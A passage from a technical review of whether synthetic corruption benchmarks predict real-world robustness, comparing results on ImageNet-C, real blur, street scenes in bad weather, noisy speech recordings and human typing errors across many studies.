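| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 47.8 | 0.3 |
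| ResNet-152, trained on 11,000 classes | 76.2 | 47.3 | 2.1 |

DeepAugment with AugMix raised accuracy on corruptions by almost 17 points but barely changed effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Training on more classes raised that effective robustness by 1.8 points but did not help on corruptions.

The next table gives the correlations for all seven natural shifts in the study, including ImageNetV2. They come from a slightly different calculation, which gives 0.25 and −0.04 for ImageNetV2.

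| Natural shift | Correlation with corruption robustness | Correlation with adversarial robustness |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.25 | −0.04 |
| ObjectNet (objects in varied scenes) | 0.06 | −0.19 |
| Frames from ImageNet videos | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Frames from YouTube videos | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Worst of several similar frames, ImageNet videos | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Worst of several similar frames, YouTube videos | 0.52 | 0.70 |
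| ImageNet-A (pictures that a ResNet-50 got wrong) | 0.02 | −0.12 |

The much-quoted figure of 0.24 is therefore a poor summary of the whole study. Robustness to corruptions was nearly useless for predicting robustness on new photographs of objects, and moderately useful for video frames. Taori and colleagues do not explain the difference. A plausible reason is that video frames are more like the pictures in ImageNet-C, since they are often softer and more heavily compressed than photographs. Training a ResNet-50 on JPEG compression raised its accuracy on the YouTube frames by 6.3 points, and training on Gaussian noise raised it by 4.0, but neither gave consistent gains on the other natural shifts.

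Taori and colleagues also found no single corruption that could stand in for all seven natural shifts. The strongest correlation with ImageNetV2 was 0.56, for changes in brightness. That figure comes from the published ImageNet-C files, which include light JPEG compression. When they applied the brightness change directly, without saving the images as JPEGs, the correlation fell to 0.34, and the one with ObjectNet fell from 0.48 to 0.11. A correlation that depends so much on the file format is a weak basis for choosing a test. The highest of several hundred correlations will also be high partly by chance.

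Even a real correlation doesn't mean that training on the corruption will help. One model in the study, trained on changes in colour saturation, lost only 1 point when the test pictures had altered saturation, compared with 12 for an ordinary model. On the video test, it lost 18 points and the ordinary model lost 19.

### Exceptions: similar video frames and more varied training data

In the "worst of several similar frames" tests, a model gets credit for a video frame only if it also classifies up to 20 neighbouring frames correctly. These frames look almost identical to people. Models trained against adversarial attacks did unusually well, with an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on the ImageNet videos and 4.9 on the YouTube videos. This makes sense, because adversarial training teaches a network to give the same answer when the picture changes slightly.

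Adversarially trained networks lost less accuracy between the easy and hard versions of the test, but this had little practical benefit because adversarial training lowers accuracy in general. An ordinary ResNet-50 gave more right answers on the hard ImageNet version. The average relative robustness of adversarially trained ResNet-50 models was −8.5 points on the ImageNet videos and −0.7 on the YouTube ones.

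Only more varied training data improved effective robustness on several natural shifts. The gains on ImageNetV2 were small, at about 1.5 points for networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures and 1.1 for one trained with 300 million extra pictures from Google. In the best case, extra data reduced the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5. Another network trained on the same Google collection had an effective robustness of −0.2, so a large training set does not guarantee a gain.

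The number of training images by itself seems to have little effect on effective robustness. When Taori and colleagues trained on random subsets of ImageNet, down to one thirty-second of the full set, accuracy fell but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 stayed the same. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reports that changing only the size of the training set also left the effective robustness of CLIP models unchanged, which rules out size as the cause of their high scores on natural shifts.

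### A thousand blurry photographs

Hendrycks and colleagues tested the link between synthetic and real damage more directly. They searched Flickr for the names of ImageNet objects together with the word "blurry" and collected 1,000 pictures in 100 classes. They then compared error rates on these pictures with those on the four simulated blurs in ImageNet-C.

| Model | Clean error (%) | Simulated blur error (%) | Real blur error (%) |
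|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 65 | 58.7 |
| with about 10 times more labelled data | 22.4 | 59 | 54.8 |
| with self-attention layers | 22.4 | 62 | 56.5 |
| with adversarial training | 46.2 | 74 | 71.6 |
| with speckle noise | 24.2 | 62 | 56.9 |
| with style transfer | 25.4 | 61 | 56.7 |
| with AugMix | 22.5 | 54 | 54.4 |
| with DeepAugment | 23.3 | 55 | 54.2 |
| with DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2 | 45 | 51.7 |
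| ResNet-152 (larger network) | 21.7 | 58 | 54.3 |

The models rank in nearly the same order in the two blur columns, with a rank correlation of about 0.94. Every method that lowered the error on simulated blur also lowered it on real blur, and adversarial training raised the error on both.

Clean accuracy can't explain all of this. Speckle noise, style transfer, and DeepAugment with AugMix each made the network slightly worse on clean pictures, yet reduced its error on real blur by 1.8, 2.0 and 7.0 points respectively. This is good evidence that some robustness to simulated damage carries over to real damage of the same general kind. But with 1,000 pictures, each error rate is uncertain by about three points either way, so the differences between the models in the middle of the table may be due to chance.

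Augmentation helped much less with other natural shifts in the same study. Hendrycks and colleagues trained networks to recognise types of business from Google Street View pictures of shopfronts in North America. On shopfronts in France, the error of an ordinary ResNet-50 rose from 27.2% to 56.7%. AugMix lowered the French error to 55.4%, while DeepAugment raised it to 59.1%. Simulated blur and noise don't prepare a network for unfamiliar architecture. In a test on clothing photographs that varied in size, viewpoint, zoom and how much of the item was hidden, the small gains from augmentation mostly matched the gains on ordinary test pictures.

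### Street scenes in real weather

Agnihotri and colleagues compared semantic segmentation models, which label every pixel of a street scene. All the models were trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes from Germany and neighbouring countries in ordinary weather. The researchers scored each model on Cityscapes pictures altered with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at the middle severity, and on ACDC, a set of similar scenes photographed at night and in real fog, rain and snow. The main score was the mean intersection over union, which divides the number of pixels in both the predicted and the true area of each class by the number in either, then averages over the classes.

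The average score under the 15 synthetic corruptions correlated with the score on ACDC at 0.759. The correlation was higher for snow (0.867) but much lower for fog (0.349) and for brightness changes compared with real night (0.270). Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable stand-in for real conditions on average, though individual corruptions can fail. They add that researchers therefore don't need to photograph such conditions. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a related paper that makes the same comparison, draws the same conclusion. The weak correlations for fog and night are hard to reconcile with it.

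These are correlations between raw scores, and the models range from UNet (2015) to InternImage (2023). Newer models would probably do better than UNet on both tests even if robustness to simulated damage were unrelated to robustness to real weather. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* found a strong correlation between segmentation models' scores on clean pictures and their scores under corruption, which supports this suspicion.

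A partial correlation shows how much this could matter. If $r_{sn}$ is the correlation between synthetic and natural scores, and $r_{sc}$ and $r_{nc}$ are their correlations with clean scores, the correlation that remains after adjusting for clean scores is

$$r_{sn\cdot c}=\frac{r_{sn}-r_{sc}\,r_{nc}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{sc}^2)(1-r_{nc}^2)}}$$

Agnihotri and colleagues do not report $r_{sc}$ or $r_{nc}$. If both were 0.7, the correlation of 0.759 would fall to 0.53, and if both were 0.85, it would fall to 0.13. The published result is therefore compatible with either a substantial link between the two kinds of robustness or almost none.

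The weak correlations for fog and night suggest that general quality is not the only factor, since it should have raised those correlations too. Brightness changes are usually among the mildest corruptions, so a model's score under them is probably close to its clean score. If so, the correlation of 0.270 means that clean scores predict performance at night poorly.

### Why the studies disagree

The choice of natural shift explains much of the disagreement. ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet contain mostly undamaged photographs that differ in their choice of objects, backgrounds and viewpoints, while Real Blurry Images and ACDC contain pictures degraded by blur, weather or darkness. Simulated blur, noise and weather have an obvious connection only with the degraded pictures.

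Both groups tested DeepAugment with AugMix, and their findings agree. Hendrycks and colleagues found that it cut a ResNet-50's error by 7 points on real blur and by 10.7 points on ImageNet-R, their collection of paintings, toys, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet objects. When Taori and colleagues added ImageNet-R to their own tests, they found an effective robustness of 10.2 points for the same method, and again none on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. The two groups therefore disagree mainly about whether a few successes justify calling ImageNet-C a guide to real-world robustness.

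The correlation also depends on which models are compared. Across all the non-standard models, Taori and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.35 between robustness to corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNet-R. When they left out the adversarially trained models and those with extra data, it rose to 0.76. Extra data can improve performance on drawings without improving performance on blur, which weakens the overall correlation. A developer comparing several augmentation methods on one network can therefore expect synthetic tests to predict natural robustness better than a buyer comparing models of every kind can.

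Adjusting for clean accuracy also matters. In an earlier study of YouTube videos, Gu and colleagues found correlations near 0.95 between accuracy under colour changes and robustness across video frames. Taori and colleagues found corresponding correlations of about 0.1 to 0.5 in their own tests. They attribute the difference partly to the earlier study not fully adjusting for clean accuracy, and partly to their own use of videos that people had checked for visible, correctly labelled objects. The result for street scenes also relies on raw scores, so it might shrink in the same way.

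### Whether robustness carries over to similar-looking damage

Mintun and colleagues suggested that gains on synthetic noise carry over to real noise that resembles something in training. The comparisons across models broadly fit this. Robustness to simulated blur carried over to real blur. Robustness to corruptions in general carried over somewhat to video frames, but hardly at all to clear photographs of new objects.

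The street scenes, however, show that human judgement of similarity is a poor guide. Agnihotri and colleagues note that their simulated snow looks different from real snow to people, yet it gave the highest correlation of all. Simulated frost also predicted performance in real fog better than simulated fog did. The frost program lays a partly transparent picture of ice crystals over the scene, and Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that a network may respond to this much as it does to fog.

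Mintun and colleagues measured similarity with the minimal sample distance, which is based on how a perturbation moves a network's internal features, so a mismatch with human perception doesn't contradict their idea. A proper test would calculate this distance between each simulated corruption and real fog, snow or night, then check whether smaller distances go with higher correlations after adjusting for clean scores. Neither Agnihotri and colleagues nor Hendrycks and colleagues did this, so the idea is plausible but untested on these data.

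*CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for models that count people in crowds, adjusts its simulated rain and snow to match real photographs. It uses two measurements of appearance for each kind of weather and requires every simulated severity to fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the real values. The paper acknowledges that matching appearance in this way doesn't establish that models would rank in the same order on real weather.

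### Predicting a ranking and predicting an error rate

Correlation ignores the scale of the scores, so a suite can rank models correctly and still give badly wrong error rates. For example, DeepAugment with AugMix cut the error on simulated blur from 65% to 45%. A developer who expected the same 20-point gain on the real blurry photographs would have predicted an error of 38.7%, but the actual error was 51.7%. About a third of the gain carried over, although the ranking was almost perfect.

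The prediction can be much better with some real data. A straight line fitted to the results of the eight other models in the table, leaving out the adversarially trained one, predicts an error of 50.0% for DeepAugment with AugMix, which is within two points of the actual error. The same line predicts 61.6% for the adversarially trained network, whose actual error was 71.6%. A developer who has tested a few models on real pictures can therefore estimate a new model's real error from its synthetic score, provided that the new model is similar to those already tested.

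Testers sometimes don't need labels for the real pictures. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) describes a method by Baek and colleagues that measures how often pairs of models give the same answer on clean pictures and on shifted ones. If clean and shifted accuracy lie on a straight line across models, these agreement rates usually lie on a line with the same slope and intercept. The tester can then find the line from unlabelled pictures and use it to predict a new model's shifted accuracy from its clean accuracy.

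The method can fail when models rely on a spurious correlation, such as a background that happened to accompany one class in training. *Accuracy on the Curve* found that accuracies then form a moon-shaped curve, and that the agreement rates form a different curve above it. An estimate from agreement would therefore be too high.

A design's rank for robustness on one set of pictures may be a poor guide to its rank on another, even under the same corruptions. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* compared segmentation designs trained and tested on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, with the same designs trained and tested on ADE20K, a set of more general scenes. Clean scores on the two sets correlated strongly, but scores under corruption correlated only weakly.

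### Problems with effective robustness for web-trained models

Measuring effective robustness requires a clean test set that matches the training data. This was easy when nearly every model was trained on ImageNet. *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) points out that it is unclear which test set should serve this purpose for models trained on web pictures. The paper argues that the measure is still useful for comparing sources of training data, because it removes the effects of training-set size and technical settings.

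*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that the choice of clean test set can reverse which models appear more robust. It compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC-15M, a collection of captioned pictures, using ImageNetV2 as the natural shift. The YFCC models appeared more robust when the clean test set was ImageNet, and the ImageNet models appeared more robust when it was taken from YFCC. In each case, the models trained on other data scored lower on the clean test, which lowered their expected score on the shifted test and made their actual score look better by comparison.

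Their remedy is to adjust for accuracy on two clean test sets at once, one for each source of training data. With clean accuracies $x$ and $y$, the expected shifted accuracy becomes

$$\mathrm{logit}(\beta(x,y))=w_x\,\mathrm{logit}(x)+w_y\,\mathrm{logit}(y)+b$$

They applied this to four natural shifts. The average effective robustness of the YFCC models fell from 2.59 points to 0.77, and that of the LAION models fell from 5.96 to 0.00. The new formula also fits much better. For ImageNet-R, the $r^2$ across ImageNet and LAION models rose from 0.216 to 0.982. For larger CLIP models from the OpenCLIP project, which Shi and colleagues had not used in the fit, average effective robustness fell from 22.59 points to 1.30, though 7.49 points remained on ImageNet-R.

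This suggests that the apparent robustness of CLIP models comes mainly from what is in their training data. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) supports this by comparing a CLIP model trained only on natural photographs from LAION with one trained on LAION's renditions. On sketches and other renditions, the effective robustness of the model trained on photographs was much closer to that of an ImageNet model. The gain in accuracy on sketches is real, but it is evidence of familiarity with sketches and gives little reason to expect similar gains on kinds of pictures that the training data lacks.

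The measure also assumes that ordinary models follow a clear trend, which is not true for some data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) trained networks on coloured handwritten digits, with some wrong labels and with colours that partly predicted the answer. Networks that were more accurate on data like the training set were also more accurate when the colour clue became weaker if few labels were wrong, but less accurate if many were. A baseline fitted to the models trained with many wrong labels would slope downwards, so of two models with the same shifted accuracy, the one with the higher clean accuracy would count as more robust.

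Shi and colleagues note that their method requires full knowledge of every model's training data, so it can't be used on models whose developers keep the data private. Most proprietary models therefore have no well-defined effective robustness, but a buyer can still compare their raw accuracy on pictures from the intended use.

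## Noise from real cameras, microphones and typing

Software adds fog or static to a finished photograph, but most real noise arises earlier, when light reaches a sensor, sound reaches a microphone or a finger misses a key. Photographs of real weather contain such noise, but researchers can't vary the weather one condition at a time. Researchers have also photographed pictures under controlled light, recorded speech in noisy places alongside simulated versions, and collected mistakes people make when writing.

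### Photographing pictures again

In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) showed 2,000 pictures from 200 ImageNet classes on a large screen in a dark room and photographed each one many times. Between shots they switched two ceiling lamps on or off and changed the camera's ISO (the sensor's sensitivity, which adds grain when it is high), shutter speed (how long the sensor collects light) and aperture (the size of the lens opening).

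Half of the pictures are for training and tuning, with four values of each setting and so 64 combinations. The other half are for testing, with three values of each and so 27 combinations. The camera took every combination with the lamps on and off, plus five shots with automatic exposure in each lighting condition. The total number of photographs is

$$1{,}000\times2\times(64+5)+1{,}000\times2\times(27+5)=202{,}000$$

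The group named the dataset ImageNet-ES, for environment and sensor.

An ordinary ResNet-50 recognised 86.3% of the original test pictures but 50.2% of the photographs taken with manual settings. Its accuracy was 80.1% at the best setting and about 5% at the worst settings. With automatic exposure, which many cameras use by default, it was 32.2%. A bright screen in a dark room may mislead the camera's light meter, so ordinary scenes might show a smaller loss. The average over manual settings would still have badly overestimated this model's accuracy with automatic exposure. It predicted rankings much better, since all 11 models in the study came in the same order under manual and automatic settings.

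Baek and colleagues then tested whether digital augmentation prepares a network for these photographs. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on the 1,000 original pictures from the tuning half. Light augmentation changed colours and tones, and strong augmentation added DeepAugment and AugMix, two methods that do well on ImageNet-C. In half the runs, they also replaced 50% of the training pictures with photographs of the screen, leaving out any too distorted to recognise. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

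| Digital augmentation | Screen photographs in training | Original pictures | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 85.8 | 51.0 | 49.6 |
| Light | no | 85.8 | 51.7 | 50.4 |
| Light and strong | no | 85.5 | 57.4 | 49.1 |
| None | yes | 86.0 | 51.8 | 55.8 |
| Light | yes | 85.8 | 51.4 | 54.5 |
| Light and strong | yes | 84.0 | 57.9 | 53.7 |

Without screen photographs in the training data, the full digital augmentation raised accuracy on ImageNet-C by 6.4 points but lowered it on ImageNet-ES by 0.5. A developer who tested only on ImageNet-C would have wrongly expected a clear improvement with a real camera. Training on screen photographs raised accuracy on ImageNet-ES by 4.1 to 6.2 points, and the best result came without any digital augmentation.

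The paper concludes that training on captured photographs also improves robustness on ImageNet-C, but the evidence is thin because the three comparisons show changes of +0.8, −0.3 and +0.5 points. The gain on ImageNet-ES is much larger. However, the training and test photographs came from the same camera, screen and room, with mostly different settings, so a new camera would be a harder test.

In the same paper, a ready-made ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix scored 61.4% across the manual settings, 11.2 points more than the ordinary one. The digital augmentation may explain this gain, but so may the pretraining dataset, which the paper lists as larger for this model. Augmentation may also help less in fine-tuning on 1,000 pictures than in full training, although the fine-tuning was enough to produce the gain on ImageNet-C.

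The method only partly reproduces ordinary photography. Baek and colleagues point out that a screen emits its own light and doesn't reproduce how light falls on solid objects. A still, flat picture also allows little motion blur or background blur, two of the main effects of a slow shutter and a wide aperture in real scenes.

A deployed system could try to reject photographs that it can't handle, but methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs don't carry over reliably either. Of the five methods in the study, ViM was best at spotting objects from unknown classes, but on ImageNet-ES it accepted many photographs that the network misclassified. The oldest method, which uses only the network's highest class probability, was better than ViM at separating right answers from wrong ones.

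### Adding noise to speech and recording speech in noise

Speech researchers usually measure errors with the word error rate. If a transcript has $S$ wrong words, $D$ missing words and $I$ extra words, and the speaker said $N$ words, then

$$\mathrm{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}$$

The rate can exceed 100% because a system can insert any number of extra words.

*Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) combines 114 perturbations with real recordings. The perturbations include background noise, echo, changes of pitch and speed, and adversarial attacks. The background noises are also recordings, but software mixes them into clean speech at a chosen volume. The unaltered recordings include accented speech, and dinner parties and meetings captured by both close and distant microphones.

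The table shows results for nine English speech recognisers. The last four columns give the rise in word error rate compared with clean speech, divided by an estimate of how much each condition lowers sound quality. This gives errors on easy conditions more weight, as the mCE does for images. The figures can be compared between models within a column, but only roughly between columns.

| Model | Clean speech (WER, %) | Added background noise | Added echo and room effects | Real gatherings, close microphone | Real gatherings, distant microphone |
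|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 8.0 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 34.9 | 40.9 |
| Whisper medium | 7.9 | 2.8 | 5.2 | 35.5 | 41.8 |
| Parakeet CTC 1.1B | 6.0 | 4.2 | 13.5 | 35.0 | 44.6 |
| Canary 1B | 6.0 | 4.4 | 15.3 | 36.7 | 45.7 |
| Parakeet RNN-T 1.1B | 5.9 | 4.2 | 11.8 | 39.8 | 48.3 |
| Whisper base | 9.6 | 8.7 | 17.9 | 47.8 | 63.9 |
| Wav2Vec 2.0 large, self-trained | 7.7 | 13.1 | 26.3 | 67.6 | 69.5 |
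| HuBERT XL | 8.4 | 15.5 | 26.4 | 71.2 | 69.5 |
| Wav2Vec 2.0 large | 9.7 | 19.0 | 37.3 | 79.9 | 77.3 |

The models rank in almost the same order with added background noise as with distant microphones (rank correlation about 0.95, calculated from the table). General quality can't explain all of this agreement, because the ranking on clean speech correlates much less with the ranking on distant recordings, at about 0.42. Part of the agreement comes from the wide gap between the top five models and the other four. The order among the top five is less consistent.

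Losses with added noise are a poor guide to the size of losses on real recordings. Whisper large-v2 has an adjusted loss of 3.1 with added noise and 40.9 at real gatherings recorded with a distant microphone. The microphone's distance seems to explain little of this gap, since a close microphone already gives 34.9. Shah and colleagues measure the loss against audiobook recordings, and adding noise to an audiobook doesn't reproduce the hesitations, interruptions or different words of people talking at a dinner party.

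Tests on one collection of real recordings don't always predict results on others. Canary ranked first on a public leaderboard built from real speech datasets, while Whisper large-v2 ranked tenth. On the average of the non-adversarial conditions in *Speech Robust Bench*, Whisper came first and Canary fifth, largely because echo and changes of pitch and speed affected Canary more. In Spanish, Canary had the lowest error on clean speech, 3.2%, and did fairly well under most perturbations. But its word error rate rose by about 205 points on accented Spanish, a failure that a developer would not have predicted from any of the tests with added noise.

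A set of recordings called CHiME-3 allows a closer comparison, because its simulated speech imitates the same situations as its real speech. Twelve people read newspaper sentences aloud on buses, in cafés, in pedestrian areas and beside streets, holding a tablet with six microphones. Researchers made the simulated speech by mixing clean speech with background noise from such places, and tried to match the properties of the real recordings. The test set has 1,320 real sentences and 1,320 simulated ones.

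In *An analysis of environment, microphone and data simulation mismatches*, Vincent, Watanabe and colleagues (2017) found that most methods performed consistently on the real and simulated sets, and that training on simulated speech could help with real speech. The exception was MVDR beamforming, which combines the microphones' signals to keep the speaker's voice and suppress other sounds. Such methods depend on small differences in how the voice reaches each microphone, which a simulation can easily make too regular.

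The same study measured how much the noises differ. It trained a statistical model $M_r$ on part of each noise recording $r$ and tested how well the model fitted a held-back part $y_{r'}$ of another recording:

$$\mathrm{LLR}(r'\mid r)=\log P(y_{r'}\mid M_r)-\log P(y_r\mid M_r)$$

A strongly negative value means that the model fits the new noise much worse than the noise it was trained on. Models of café noise fitted street noise well, averaging 0.2, but models of street noise fitted café noise badly, averaging −10.0. Vincent and colleagues attribute this difference to café noise being more varied. Training on varied noise may therefore prepare a model for uniform noise, but not the other way round.

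These differences barely affected the speech recognisers, especially when their training data contained several environments. Only the number of microphones mattered much. This is good evidence that robustness carries over between kinds of everyday background noise. The evidence doesn't cover very different conditions, because the speakers held the tablet 20 to 50 centimetres from their mouths, which kept echo low in all four places.

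Similar error rates on real and simulated speech can still be misleading. *Scenario Aware Speech Recognition* (2021) used CHiME-4, a harder version of the test with fewer microphones. Its baseline system had a word error rate of 11.68% on real speech and 11.98% on simulated speech. Adding an input meant to describe the acoustic setting cut the rate to 10.29% on real speech but left it almost unchanged on simulated speech, at 12.03%. A team with only the simulated test would have discarded this useful change. The development set showed the same pattern, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

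Few datasets allow this comparison. *ctPuLSE* (2024), which introduces a method for cleaning up distant speech, reports that CHiME-4 was the only dataset with real and simulated versions, paired close and distant microphones, a recognition test and one target speaker per recording. The evidence that simulation closely matches reality therefore comes mainly from recordings of people reading prepared sentences into a tablet.

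### Training on artificial typos to handle real ones

For text, two studies of machine translation had opposite results. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, collected real spelling mistakes in French, German and Czech from Wikipedia's edit history and from the writing of language learners. They then replaced every word in transcripts of TED talks for which they had a recorded error. This changed about 40% of the words in the French and German tests and half in the Czech test.

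They compared the real mistakes with four artificial kinds: swapping two neighbouring letters within a word, scrambling all letters except the first and last, scrambling the whole word, and replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard. The table shows results for German with a network that reads words letter by letter. The scores are BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

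| Training text | Clean test | Letter swaps | Keyboard errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 34.8 | 9.3 | 6.4 | 14.0 |
| Keyboard errors | 32.9 | 10.1 | 33.3 | 13.9 |
| Fully scrambled words | 33.7 | 33.4 | 3.0 | 14.5 |
| Scrambled words and keyboard errors | 32.0 | 31.6 | 31.2 | 15.6 |
| Natural errors | 25.8 | 8.2 | 4.8 | 34.6 |
| All three | 31.3 | 30.9 | 29.8 | 31.6 |

Training on keyboard errors almost entirely removed the damage from keyboard errors but did not help with natural ones. Training on natural errors worked well on natural errors, but that score probably overstates how well the method would handle unfamiliar misspellings. The German list has errors for only 1,344 words, averaging 2.5 per word. Since the errors in the training and test texts came from the same list, the network could have learned many of the misspellings individually.

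*Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues, 2019) used the same translation task and similar lists of real mistakes. When the test text contained as many natural errors as the lists allowed, training on artificial noise raised the German score from 12.5 to 23.3, recovering half of the points lost to the errors. It recovered 28% of the loss in French and 21% in Czech. Scores on clean text changed by less than one point in all three languages.

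Training on noise helped much more when the text contained more errors. It added 3.4 points when natural errors affected about 10% of the German words, but only 0.2 points when they affected 2.4%.

The two training mixtures differed in several ways at once:

| | Noise that did not help (2017) | Noise that helped (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Error types | swaps, scrambling, neighbouring keys | deletions, insertions, random replacements, swaps |
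| Words altered | all, or all with at least four letters | about 40% |
| Repetition | one fixed noisy copy of the text | new errors in each pass through the text |
| Network | recurrent | transformer |

Karpukhin and colleagues credit deletions and insertions, which change a word's length and the distances between its letters. None of the four artificial kinds of noise in Belinkov and Bisk's earlier study did this. Of the roughly 40 natural German errors that Belinkov and Bisk examined, 32% were omitted letters. Another 34% were phonetic misspellings, such as *Tud* for *Tut*.

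Karpukhin and colleagues tested their explanation by training on each type of error alone and then on all types but one. The German score on natural errors was 12.5 without training noise and 23.3 with all four types.

| Error type | Training on this type only | Training on the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 17.4 | 15.0 |
| Insertion | 15.0 | 18.8 |
| Replacement | 12.0 | 20.2 |
| Swap | 14.0 | 23.1 |

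Most of the gain disappeared without deletions. Replacements and swaps alone did little, which fits the earlier failure with similar noise. The noise types also interact. Replacement was slightly harmful by itself, so a developer who tried one type at a time would have left it out, but removing it from the mixture lowered the score by 3.1 points.

The choice of error types therefore explains much of the difference between the two studies. The share of altered words and the use of fresh errors may also matter, but nobody varied either while keeping the error types the same. In images, differences in the strength of the training noise also complicate the dispute over whether training on one kind of static helps with another.

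Training on these artificial errors didn't consistently improve translation of real posts from Reddit. The score rose from 23.6 to 24.1 for French to English and fell from 21.1 to 20.6 for English to French. Karpukhin and colleagues suggest that misspellings are a small part of what makes such posts difficult. The posts also contain new words, emoticons, unusual grammar and abbreviations such as *catho* for *catholique*, which random letter errors are unlikely to reproduce.

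A broader model of human error did help with text from real users. In *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts*, Náplava, Popel and colleagues (2021) used collections of corrected writing to estimate how often people make different mistakes. Their program imitates errors in accents, capitals, spelling, word endings, punctuation, spacing, word order and common phrases. They trained a Czech-to-English system partly on text with these errors and tested it on 2,223 sentences that visitors had typed into a translation website. The score rose from 43.3 to 47.0. The system trained without the added errors scored 50.9 on manually corrected versions of the same sentences, so the training recovered about half of the loss caused by users' errors.

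The collections also show how much noise a test should contain. In English, corrections affected 4.7% of the words and punctuation marks written by native-speaking students and 6.6 to 11.7% of those written by learners. In Czech, the figure was 15.6% for web discussions and about 22% for essays by learners. Many of these errors are grammatical, so typing mistakes alone are rarer. Few users make typos in 40 or 70% of their words, although tests with that many may help to distinguish between models.

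Náplava and colleagues concluded that the amount of noise matters far more than the mix of error types. They compared groups of writers who all make many kinds of mistake, in different proportions. The result on deletions comes from Karpukhin and colleagues, who removed whole error types from training. Changing the proportions may matter little as long as every important type is present, which would reconcile the two results.

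### Simulating people who type

Recorded typing errors are scarce in most languages, so newer studies of language models try to simulate how people type. MulTypo, a simulator built by Zhao and colleagues, is more likely to alter longer words and letters towards the middle or end of a word. It replaces a letter with one from a neighbouring key, adds a letter, drops one or swaps two. It swaps letters only if a touch typist would type them with different hands, since such slips usually happen when one hand gets ahead of the other.

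The group asked people whether sentences with these typos looked natural, and did the same for sentences with random typos. In English, people accepted an average of 10.0 out of 15 sentences with typos from the simulator and 4.8 with random typos. The simulator also did better in every other language tested except Arabic, where it averaged 6.0 and random typos averaged 6.6.

The simulated typos looked natural to people, but they predicted accuracy on text with real typos no better than random typos did. The comparison of simulated, random and Wikipedia typos on gemma-3-4b-it covered four tasks besides school mathematics. The paper describes the simulated typos' effect as generally between those of the other two, but in its figures they lowered accuracy less than the Wikipedia typos in 13 of 15 comparisons. At 10 and 40 typos per hundred words, the simulated and random typos came about equally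 close to the Wikipedia results, with average gaps of 2 to 3 points. At 70, the average gap was 2.3 points for random typos and 8.8 for simulated ones.

Some of the Wikipedia errors change the meaning of the text, which may account for part of the gap at high rates. But a developer who relied on the simulator alone would probably underestimate the harm from mistakes like those on Wikipedia. *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists* (Alavi, Yeltay and colleagues, 2025) also found that, on mathematics problems, the Wikipedia errors lowered six language models' accuracy more than random punctuation did at any of three strengths. Taking a majority vote over 25 answers raised accuracy in general but did not close the gap.

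Results in English may be a poor guide to other languages. With 10 typos per hundred words, the Qwen models that Zhao and colleagues tested lost 5.6% of their score in English and 17.5% in Bengali. The Gemma models scored slightly higher with typos than without them in English, but lost 11.9% in Russian.

### Typed questions and spoken ones

*Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (Hu, Segura and colleagues, August 2026) extended this approach to dictation. Its test suite, HIVE, has 17 ways of altering a question, called operators. Six imitate typing slips, and 11 imitate what reaches a model when someone speaks. HIVE simulates human errors instead of recording them, and it uses no real speech or speech recogniser. Fixed rules produce the typing errors, and a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, writes most of the "spoken" questions.

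The researchers tested five language models with about 7 to 14 billion parameters on six sets of questions in mathematics, programming, science and common misconceptions. To combine the sets, they took the geometric mean of the ratios between noisy and clean accuracy. The relative loss is

$$1-\left(\prod_{b=1}^{6}\frac{A_b^{\text{noisy}}}{A_b^{\text{clean}}}\right)^{1/6}$$

where $A_b$ is the accuracy on set $b$. Six rewrites of whole questions into spoken or dictated form cost 9.7% on average, and the six keyboard errors cost 3.0%.

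Much of the first figure comes from one rewrite, which imitates a dictation tool that compresses what the user said. It lowered performance by 24.1%, while the other five lowered it by an average of 6.8%. Compression sometimes changes the question itself, so a different answer isn't always a failure of robustness. When the researchers kept only the questions that a language model judged to be unchanged in meaning, compression lowered performance by 14.9%, and the average drop for all six rewrites shrank to 7.4%.

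The comparison between speech and typing also depends on how many typos the researchers chose to add. In a separate experiment, accuracy hardly changed until about 12% of the words contained an error, and then dropped quickly. With an error in every word, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by 30 to 40 points. Compression, the most harmful spoken rewrite, lowered it by 26 points on the same kind of problems in the main experiment. Typos did the most harm when they were concentrated in fewer words. Three errors in each of 20% of the words lowered accuracy about twice as much as one error in each of 50%. Dictation is therefore not always riskier than typing. On multiple-choice questions, the two lowered accuracy by about the same amount even at the standard settings.

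Neighbouring-key typos lowered accuracy by 3.07 points and random-letter typos by 3.61. This difference is in the same direction as in the MulTypo results, but it is small compared with the run-to-run variation in the models' answers. The significance test also counts five repetitions on each of five models as 25 independent results, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

Hu and colleagues attribute most of the losses to changes in the question's tokens. A typo can turn one familiar token into several unfamiliar fragments. For example, a model might read "breakfast" as one token but "breakfadt" as "break", "fad" and "t", so the typo removes one token and adds three. They measured separately how many original tokens survived each operator and how many new ones appeared.

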